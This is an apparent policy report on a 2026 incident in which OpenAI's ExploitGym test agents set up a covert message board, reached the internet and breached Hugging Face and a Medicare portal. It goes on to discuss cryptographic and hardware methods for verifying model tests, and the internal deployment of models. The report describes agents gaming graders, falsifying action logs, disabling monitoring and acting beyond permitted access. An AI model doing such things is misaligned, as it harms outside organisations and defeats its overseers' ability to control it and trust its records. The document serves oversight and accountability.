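OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. The agents were not supposed to have internet access or contact with each other. Some had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store, reached the internet, and used exposed login credentials to get into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report on the incident is the source for the main events.

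| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to similar behaviour in an ExploitGym run, and they decide not to stop it |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of the software store, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
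| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a breach |
| 19–20 July | After a new alert, OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the breach publicly four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably involved. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data.

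OpenAI went public within about a day of making the connection, but about eight weeks after the first sighting by staff. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board. If OpenAI had been required to report near misses, a government could have received a warning on 27 June, two weeks before the attack.

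### What the investigators could see

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research investigated how the agents had behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them:

- more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board
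- about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning
- conversations with nine of its researchers
- free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, worth about $400,000.

The free computing alone cost as much as a whole audit at the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' four levels might.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI had blocked its own researchers from using it too. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for each dataset.

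To check whether OpenAI had given them enough transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Other auditors could use this method, because a company that withheld transcripts would leave some messages with no matching transcript. But even if all 100 messages had a match, about 3% of all messages could still lack one, and OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts. Agents had also gained administrator control of the store by the time OpenAI copied the messages, so they could have deleted some. METR thinks this is unlikely but cannot rule it out.

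The investigators had planned a single two-day visit. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, which partly overlapped with the first set. They learned only on the third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in a joint project, usually meant a particular agent that had organised much of the cheating. They would have misunderstood this agent's role if the work had ended on schedule.

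### Analysis by AI

Many of the transcripts contained millions of tokens. If they averaged two million tokens, a person reading 20,000 tokens an hour would need about 65 working years to read all 1,300 transcripts. The investigators therefore left most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. They did find that one AI analyst missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and that another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One described an attempt to slip a malicious change into Hugging Face's code but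 did not make clear that the attempt was deceptive.

People checked samples of this work but had to accept much of it on trust. An open-weight model from another developer, running on OpenAI's computers, could have given them a partly independent second reading without sending the transcripts elsewhere, though it would probably have made some of the same mistakes.

### Where the accounts differ

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the outside report is 91. The outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

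OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. They had already found a way to generate the answers within hours, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them, so they looked for ways to fool it. Hiding the answers better would help if agents were trying to steal them, but it would not remove the motive METR described.

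According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from its own records, and its investigators also believed that the agents were after test materials and solutions. A victim can see what an intruder took but not the intruder's reasoning. METR's explanation is more convincing because its investigators had the agents' reasoning, although AI analysts had read most of it for them.

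The reports also seem to conflict on tampering. METR found false records of agents' actions in at least 96 transcripts, more than 7% of the total. All were small experiments and easy to spot. OpenAI reports that it observed attempts to manipulate such records, but that none affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. The two findings may concern different runs or different logs. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had not agreed to check it, so neither report resolves the apparent conflict.

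OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of events, including impossible tasks. But METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, so impossible tasks were common even if the full combination was rare.

Reassuringly, agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood. OpenAI likewise found that most of the deception was aimed at automated graders.

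### What the investigation left out

OpenAI chose the period investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from its last week. That period excluded the first message boards in May and the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, the company's response or its planned fixes. The public therefore has only OpenAI's own account of most of the missed warnings. These warnings reflect worst on the company, and it deserves some credit for reporting them.

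OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators state in their report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They could quote only thirty passages of the agents' original reasoning and had to paraphrase others.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted a fuller inquiry into whether particular training runs had taught the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. It estimated that this could take weeks or months. A short investigation gives governments basic facts sooner, but they should not treat it as evidence that the problem has been fixed.

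### The Medicare portal

IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the agent that entered the Medicare portal to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. On 19 June, the agent ran commands on the portal's server and retrieved internal files and unpublished statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records.

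Nobody noticed the Medicare breach for almost eight weeks, and the Australian government's own systems did not detect it. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, during a review of past training and test runs that it started after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age reports that the review covered billions of runs. Without the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI might have found the breach much later or not at all.

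OpenAI then took 29 days to notify the government. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the notification. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach by then.

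The email notification arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, in a mailbox for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, found it the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach on 19 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September.

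The email came 83 days after the breach, and OpenAI took 54 of those days to record the problem. A legal deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident could have removed most of the other 29 days, but the government would still have learned almost two months late. To shorten the first 54 days, developers have to monitor their agents better, or the organisations whose systems the agents reach have to detect those agents sooner.

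The email was also incomplete. In it, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials. On 28 September, the company published a fuller account with an apology. That account, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), as relayed by IT-Online, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The review may have progressed in the meantime, but an agency that relied on the email would have had less reason to change its passwords. Early notices are bound to contain errors, so a government should ask for a quick provisional report and prompt corrections.

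### Other developers and a government tester

Other developers had similar incidents. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed its role at Hugging Face, Anthropic reported that its models had breached three real organisations during wrongly configured tests, with some breaches as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The public therefore did not learn of the earliest breach for about three months or more. Google and Meta have also disclosed that their agents accessed outside systems (Jose and Thomas, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, 2026).

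A government can sometimes find such behaviour itself. METR notes that other companies' agents have set up improvised message boards, and refers to an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing. When a government institute runs the test, officials can see the logs immediately and don't need the developer to notify them. But they can test only the models a developer lets them test, so they could not have tested the experimental model in the Medicare case unless OpenAI had offered it.

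### How long the information took

| Incident | Event | Developer discovered it | Government told | Public told | Who revealed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Unclear | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic |
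| OpenAI training run | 20 September | Within minutes, according to California | Unclear | By 25 September | OpenAI |

In the last case, an agent escaped its restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that the run continued for another two hours because nothing stopped it automatically. The incident may have been detected quickly because OpenAI had tightened its security after the July attack, but it was also a simpler incident.

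Four cases are too few for a meaningful average, and they are unrepresentative because the table can include only incidents that someone has found and revealed. Unnoticed breaches may already have gone unreported for longer than any of these. Still, the Medicare case shows that a government can remain unaware of a breach of its own systems for almost three months, and the Hugging Face case shows that a developer can learn of an attack from the news before it knows its own agents were involved.

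The empty cells in the government column are a problem because outsiders often cannot tell whether officials received a private warning before the public did. Australia is an exception, because Albanese himself announced the date of the notification. Emails that a minister later tabled in parliament at a senator's request added details of how the warning had moved through the government. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* describes disclosure of such breaches in Australia as still up to the companies, a situation that would be familiar in most countries.

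### California's lawsuit

In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California alleges that OpenAI had by then publicly reported 27 cases of losing control of its agents, although it had told state investigators of more than 80. If both figures are correct and use the same definition, the public knew of about a third of the cases. Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that Attorney General Rob Bonta also accused the company of failing to provide detailed information on dozens of incidents.

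No court has ruled on these allegations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the company itself reported the 80 cases and that nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks. The cases could also vary widely in severity. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, for example, OpenAI's agents tried and failed to get past access controls, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public already. A government would learn little about the danger from a count that gives this case the same weight as the one at Hugging Face.

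OpenAI replied that California appeared to be singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This reply is a reasonable defence of how OpenAI handled the Hugging Face incident, where it disclosed more than any law required, but it does not address the allegation about the incidents OpenAI had not made public.

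California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The state is also asking the court to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to make it surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company far more.

Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old records, and METR relied on the company's transcripts to reconstruct the July attack. If an agent disabled monitoring before it acted, a later review might find no record of what it did.

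## Can one country verify another's test results without seeing its secrets?

In the Hugging Face case, METR and Redwood worked from records that OpenAI supplied and analysed them with OpenAI's own model. A rival government would be unlikely to accept such evidence. If told that Heron had exploited 40 of 100 flawed programs, it might suspect the developer of testing a weaker model or changing the score. It could check by running the test itself, but no developer would hand its weights to a rival state. The rival might also want to keep its test secret, since a good cyber test can contain software flaws that nobody has repaired.

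The result for Heron combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | How a developer could cheat | Evidence that would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer tested Heron | Test a weaker model under the same name | A fingerprint of Heron's file, published before the test |
| It used the agreed test | Swap in easier programs or cut the token limit | A fingerprint of the test and its settings |
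| Heron exploited 40 programs | Change the score | A signed record or a mathematical proof of the calculation |
| Heron is the model now in use | Test one version and run another | Fresh evidence with later answers |

The last claim can be false even if the developer is honest. For example, a safeguard may reroute some requests to an older model, as with Opus 5.5.

### Publishing a fingerprint

A cryptographic commitment fixes a piece of information without revealing it. The developer puts Heron's file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint before the test. If anyone later swaps or edits the file, its fingerprint will no longer match the published one.

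Suppose Heron had only four weights: 4, 7, 2 and 9. A toy hash function could multiply each weight by its position and add the results:

(1 × 4) + (2 × 7) + (3 × 2) + (4 × 9) = 60

The developer publishes 60. If it later produces a file whose third weight is 3, the sum is 63, which exposes the change. But the toy function is easy to cheat, because the weights 6, 6, 2 and 9 also give 60. A real hash function such as SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one.

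The fingerprint hides the weights because nobody can guess billions of numbers. It would protect a test score much less well, because the rival could compute the fingerprint of every score from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. To prevent this, the developer attaches a long random number to the score before computing the fingerprint, and reveals both later.

Before either side shows the other anything, the developer should share a fingerprint of Heron's weights and the testers should share one of their questions. The developer then cannot train Heron on the questions, and the testers cannot change the questions after seeing Heron's answers. The developer's fingerprint should also cover Heron's prompts, tools and filters, because a fingerprint of the weights alone would stay the same if the developer removed Heron's hacking tools before the test.

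Commitments leave two problems unsolved. Comparing fingerprints requires the file, which the rival is not allowed to have, and a matching file does not show that Heron produced the answers. Hardware attestation and zero-knowledge proofs solve both problems in different ways.

### Hardware attestation

In hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement that particular software ran on it unaltered. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a version for testing AI models inside a secure enclave, the protected part of a computer that some auditors have tried. For Heron, it would work like this:

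1. The developer and the rival government inspect the program that will run the test and agree on it.
2. A computer loads the program into an enclave, which even the computer's owner cannot look into. The chip measures the loaded software and signs the measurement with a key that never leaves the chip.
3. Both sides check the signature. The developer then encrypts Heron, and the rival encrypts its questions, so that only the enclave can read them.
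4. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall score.
5. The chip signs a statement that links the score to the fingerprints of the model, the test program and the questions. Anyone can read the statement in a public log.
6. When someone uses Heron later, a new enclave checks the model's fingerprint against the log and stops if they differ.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud servers. They ran three standard benchmarks of 500 prompts each on Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model with 8 billion weights. They compressed the model to fit into the enclave and compared it with the full version on a GPU, the kind of chip that usually runs AI models.

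| | Enclave, compressed model | GPU, full model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Score on MMLU | 51.4% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token. Most of the difference came from the lack of a GPU, since an ordinary processor without an enclave already cost 21.7 times as much. The enclave roughly doubled that cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to as little as five times on GPUs with built-in enclaves. When they wrote, however, such an enclave could not extend across several GPUs, which the largest models require.

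A government could easily afford this but might have to wait a long time for results. At the prototype's speed, running an agent that generated two million tokens would cost about $116 and take twelve and a half days. The lower MMLU score is also a problem, because the signed result describes a compressed and somewhat weaker model. The enclave can attest that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two are equally dangerous.

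Companies already use attestation to protect customers' data. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an article on a company website, cites Google's Private AI Compute as an example. Developers also have their own reasons to improve the technology. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents it as a way to protect both model weights and users' data. Governments could therefore build on equipment that companies want anyway.

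Enclaves are hard to use between rival states because everyone has to trust the chip's maker, which controls the signing keys. In the prototype, the maker was Amazon. Researchers have also found several ways to attack enclaves, such as giving the processor false information about where its memory is. A state with physical possession of the machine could spend months on such attacks. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI*, written by independent scientists who advise the United Nations, expresses doubt that current enclaves could keep data confidential from every state.

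The machine's location matters for the same reason. The rival has to worry about forged results if the machine is in the developer's country, and the developer about theft if it is in the rival's. The two sides could run the test on chips from several makers and each rely on the result from the chip it trusts, but Schnabl and colleagues point out that breaking any one of the enclaves would then expose the model and the questions.

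### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. The checker does not have to trust the computer that did the calculation. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied a compact form of such proofs, the zkSNARK, to model tests:

1. The developer converts the model into a long list of simple arithmetic steps and publishes a fingerprint of its weights.
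2. The model answers a test question in the usual way.
3. The developer computes a proof that weights with this fingerprint turn this question into this answer.
4. The checker runs a short program on the question, answer, fingerprint and proof, which either accepts or rejects the proof.
5. The developer can combine the proofs for all the questions into one proof of the total score, which keeps the individual answers secret.

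It may seem odd that a short program can check an enormous calculation. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that A × B = C. The checker can pick a random column of numbers, r, and test whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

If each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, while this test takes three million. If C contains even one wrong number, a random r from a large enough range will almost certainly expose it. The test doesn't keep A and B secret, because the checker sees both. Zero-knowledge systems apply similar random checks to committed numbers and mix in further random values, so that the checker learns nothing useful about the weights.

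Producing a proof takes far longer than checking it. South and colleagues tested a language model with only 250,000 weights. Producing one proof took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and required a 219-gigabyte file of settings, while checking it took 2.7 seconds.

Later systems are much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, an early system for large language models, and the survey *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) gives a figure for zkPyTorch. In November, Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presented a prover that runs on one GPU. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that Anthropic released FlashProve the same month and built it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA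 escribió* (2026) gives Anthropic's figure for an earlier system, VerInf, on the same model.

| System | Model | Weights | Time to produce a proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one inference |
| zkPyTorch | Llama-3 8B | 8 billion | 150 seconds per token |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | About 51 seconds per token |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | About 0.02 seconds per token |
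| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | About 0.009 seconds per token |

These figures come from different hardware and cover different lengths of text, so small differences between them mean little. The zkPyTorch figure is particularly uncertain because, as noze notes, its preprint describes no experimental set-up. But the progress is too large to be explained by differences in hardware and text length. FlashProve proves more than 100 tokens per second for a model 1.6 million times as large as the one South and colleagues used in 2024.

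A FlashProve proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and one processor thread can check it in 21 seconds. A small country could therefore check proofs without any AI chips. The developer needs about 39 minutes to commit to the model, and the commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a comparison of published systems, lists reported slowdowns of 10 to 1,000 times. No developer would accept 94 times the GPU time for every answer, but South and colleagues suggest answering first and proving later, only when someone asks. If a checker demanded proofs for one randomly chosen answer in 1,000, the developer's GPU time would rise by less than 10%.

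Random checks can still catch a substitution. If the developer secretly used another model for 1% of its answers, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. The developer has to commit to all its answers before it learns which ones will be checked, because otherwise it could run the true model only for those.

### Limits of the new proof systems

FlashProve and Sable prove that an integer version of a model produced an answer. Commercial services usually run models with floating-point numbers, whose rounding can vary with the hardware and the order of the calculation. FlashProve's integer model chose a different next token from the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another, according to Solberg. If the differences were independent and occurred at 6.8% of positions, only about one 100-token answer in 1,100 would match throughout. Ticong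 reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer model's first choice at every position.

A developer that wanted to prove its everyday answers exactly would therefore have to offer the integer version to its customers. This matters less for a one-off capability test, because a model's wording can change while it remains about as capable. In Solberg's tests, the integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general knowledge test and a mathematics test.

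The length of the text is a bigger obstacle. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, which is enough for a multiple-choice question. The UK institute gave models up to 100 million tokens for its simulated attack on a company network. One GPU running FlashProve could process that many in about ten and a half days, so speed isn't the main problem. But an agent has to use a long history of earlier text, and the computation needed to relate each token to all the earlier ones grows with the square of the length. Sable reaches 16,384 tokens, far fewer than many agent tasks need.

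Sable also does not fully hide the weights. Solberg estimates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so the system suits open models, whose weights anyone can download. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and the time it takes to produce a proof might reveal something about the weights.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that needs less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. The developer commits to the intermediate results of a calculation, and the checker examines a random path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the check about 12. A single check could miss a small change elsewhere in the network, and each check reveals the weights along its path. These limits would make the method less suitable for two governments that distrust each other than for a customer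 who suspects a cloud company of using a cheaper model.

FlashProve is a research prototype, and Anthropic has announced no plans to add it to its commercial Claude services. Even so, the most practical use of these methods may be proving which model is running, so that an auditor could confirm that the model it tested is the one in use. *AViD Workshop 2026*, the web page for a workshop on AI verification, treats such proof as feasible now.

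### What a valid proof leaves open

South and colleagues concede that a proof of a test result is only as useful as the test. A valid proof can certify a score that is too low because of weak elicitation or because Heron failed on purpose. The two governments would have to agree before the test on what elicitation is adequate, and cryptography cannot help them decide that.

A proof about a model's calculations doesn't cover everything that determines the result when the test is of an AI agent. When Heron attacks a practice network, its commands run on other computers, and a separate program decides whether the attack succeeded. South and colleagues considered it much harder to prove a score privately when the test involves running the model's code. An enclave could contain the practice network and the scoring program as well as the model, so hardware attestation is probably closer to practical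 use than zero-knowledge proofs for tests of dangerous cyber skills.

Errors in the proof software could also matter. Anthropic's team wrote a formal mathematical proof that the FlashProve protocol is sound, but the team does not guarantee that the paper, the formal protocol and the working program all match, so a rival state would want to write its own checking program.

The developer might also have a second, undeclared model. A perfect proof about Heron would not reveal it.

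Even a correct and private score shows a rival how good the developer's model, Heron, is at cyberattacks. The two sides could agree to release only whether Heron scores above or below a threshold. This would reveal less, but it would weaken early warning because the rival couldn't tell a model just below the threshold from one far below it.

### Accounting for computing power

Governments can verify some things without testing a model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists four sources of evidence: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware that attests to what it did, and protected whistleblowers. It considers computing power one of the most promising things to verify. Frontier models need a lot of it, large data centres are hard to hide, and chips are much harder to copy than data or software. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced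 AI chips, so a verification system could start with only a few companies cooperating.

A simple calculation sets an upper limit on what a data centre can train:

operations = number of chips × operations per second × seconds

Suppose inspectors count 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second. In 30 days the site could perform at most 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations, about half of the 10²⁶ threshold in the American state laws. The inspectors could rule out a complete training run above the threshold at that site in that month without seeing any code. But many AI chips work about twice as fast with less precise numbers, which would bring the total just above 10²⁶. An agreement would therefore have to specify which operations count.

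The brief describes a reporting system built on such figures. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the computing power would confirm the notification before granting access to its chips. This could give other countries months of warning before a model's first test result. A developer could get around a national version of the system by renting chips in a country that didn't take part.

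Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because better methods can produce the same ability with fewer operations. A government should treat a large training run as a reason to ask for capability tests, but it should not assume that a model is safe because its training run was small.

### Meters, inspections and a shared test room

Inspectors could attach power meters and network monitors to existing data centres and seal them so that any tampering would show. These devices would record how much energy the chips used and how much data moved between them. Large training runs usually keep thousands of chips in constant contact, so inspectors might be able to tell training from ordinary use by the patterns. According to the brief, the devices could not verify anything about the computation inside the chips. They could help confirm that a large training run took place, for example, but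 not what the model had learned.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a system that rival states could add to existing equipment under an agreement similar to an arms control treaty. The paper is a working draft, and Cankaya invites experts in security, engineering and international policy to find mistakes in it. Chips with built-in verification could eventually verify more, but they would take years to design and deploy. Expert estimates in the UN brief range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

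Human inspectors could check meters, compare chips' serial numbers with purchase records and look for unexplained cables. They would see less of a company's research than a commercial auditor does. But a data centre's location and capacity can also be strategically sensitive, so some governments would still refuse inspections.

The brief also suggests that the parties build and guard neutral data centres together. To test Heron jointly there, the two governments might first buy ten identical computers. Inspectors would take apart nine chosen at random and use the tenth for the test. If one side had tampered with two or more, at least one of them would be among the nine. If it had tampered with only one, the inspectors would still have a 90% chance of finding it, provided they could recognise the tampering.

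Staff from both countries would then disconnect the computer from all networks, load Heron and the questions, and run an agreed program that displayed one score. Afterwards they would destroy the storage together. This process would be slow, and the developer would have to bring its most valuable file into a room it did not fully control. The process would be practical for a few important tests a year but not for every update.

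### What researchers have demonstrated

| Method | Demonstrated | Still a proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commitments | Everyday checks that a software file is unchanged | A fingerprint of a whole AI system, with its tools and filters, that rival states accept |
| Hardware attestation | Three benchmarks on a compressed model with 8 billion weights | A frontier model tested on a machine that a hostile state could attack |
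| Zero-knowledge proofs | Short texts from an open model with 400 billion weights | Long agent tasks on closed commercial models |
| Compute accounting | Notification of large models within the EU | An international register that cloud companies check before each large run |
| Meters and shared test rooms | Similar equipment and inspections in arms control | A working version for AI |

The demonstrations support a modest agreement better than an ambitious one. Two governments could already exchange model fingerprints and use an enclave to run short question-and-answer tests on small models, but they could not yet rely on the same equipment to show that a frontier agent cannot attack a power grid.

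### The nuclear comparison

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has checked countries' nuclear declarations for decades. Its inspectors compare a site's records with what they measure, using an equation much like a shop's stocktake:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 30 and ships 20. It should have 110 kilograms left. If inspectors measure 106, 4 kilograms are missing. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount from which someone could make a bomb, so the gap is about half that amount. Inspectors also put seals on containers, install cameras and take samples for laboratories to analyse.

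Weighing alone is not precise enough at large plants, which is partly why inspectors also rely on seals and cameras. If a plant handled 8,000 kilograms a year with a measurement error of 1%, its count could be off by 80 kilograms, ten times the IAEA's figure.

AI capability is much harder to count than plutonium. An employee can copy a model's file in minutes, and a model can gain abilities when its owner improves the software around it. Plutonium can't be copied or made more powerful in these ways. Physics also gives a reasonable estimate of how much plutonium makes a bomb, while experts disagree about what test score makes a model dangerous.

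The comparison fits chips better. Inspectors can count them, few factories can make the best ones, and running many of them takes a lot of electricity. But the number of chips grows every year, and the same chips that can train a dangerous model can also recommend films or forecast the weather, so an agency that tracked every chip would also have to watch a large part of the ordinary economy.

Nuclear arms control is also a useful precedent for protecting secrets during inspections. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' design. The two sides had agreed in advance on the one fact inspectors needed and how to hide the rest. An enclave that releases only Heron's score follows the same principle.

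The United States and China, the countries that matter most for AI, have less experience of IAEA inspection than most countries because, as recognised nuclear-weapon states, they accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. The United States has exchanged arms inspectors with Russia, but China has never had such an arrangement with either country.

Inspectors who check only what a government declares can miss a secret programme, as happened in Iraq. In the 1980s the IAEA inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites while the government ran a secret weapons programme in undeclared buildings, some of them at a site that inspectors visited. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the agency drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it. An AI agreement would need similar rights from the start, because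 a developer can move a model to another data centre far more easily than Iraq could move a uranium plant.

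## Which risky models would this monitoring miss?

Present rules leave out many models, so their developers can avoid monitoring without hiding them. Some of these models are still in internal use, and some were trained with too little computing power to be covered. Others are altered copies of open models or belong to a military.

### Models in internal use

A government that sees only released models would miss developers' newest and most capable ones, which developers usually use internally for weeks or months before release. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before launching it. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it, according to Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. If time horizons (the length of tasks that models can complete) double every four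 months, an internal model six weeks ahead of released models would have a time horizon about a quarter longer than theirs, and one six months ahead would have a time horizon nearly three times as long.

A model can do more damage inside the company that developed it than in a customer's hands. It may be able to change the company's code, start training runs or read security logs, and staff often use "helpful-only" versions that don't refuse any requests. Delaney and colleagues describe how such a model could corrupt the training of its successor or copy its own weights outside the company. A dishonest employee could also steal the model or use it to plan an attack. The breaches at Hugging Face and Medicare both involved unreleased models. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of internal development and testing grow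 as models become more capable.

Companies may also wait longer before releasing models, because a company whose model greatly speeds up its own research has a reason to keep that model from competitors.

Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose regular reports on every model that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", which shape its research, training or core systems. This includes models that customers can use too. The reports would cover the models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, starting with four items:

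- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
- how the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones
- what safeguards the internal models have
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

The share of changes that people review would be especially useful for horizon scanning, because a steady fall would suggest the company was handing its research over to AI. The comparison with public models would be less useful as worded, because a company would only have to say how abilities differ "broadly" and could do so in one vague sentence.

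A developer would report every 90 days, or sooner if its internal use of AI changed significantly. Regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details, and the public would get a summary. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate the risks if nobody checks, but they think it has little incentive to mislead because the written record could later be used against it. This seems optimistic, because a false record harms the developer only if someone discovers the truth.

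Current rules reach internal use only partly, though they have improved since April 2025, when Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that its governance "appears absent". The California and New York laws call for summaries of internal risks about every three months. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, identify several weaknesses in these laws:

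- Companies must review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word.
- Officials receive only summaries, without the test data behind them.
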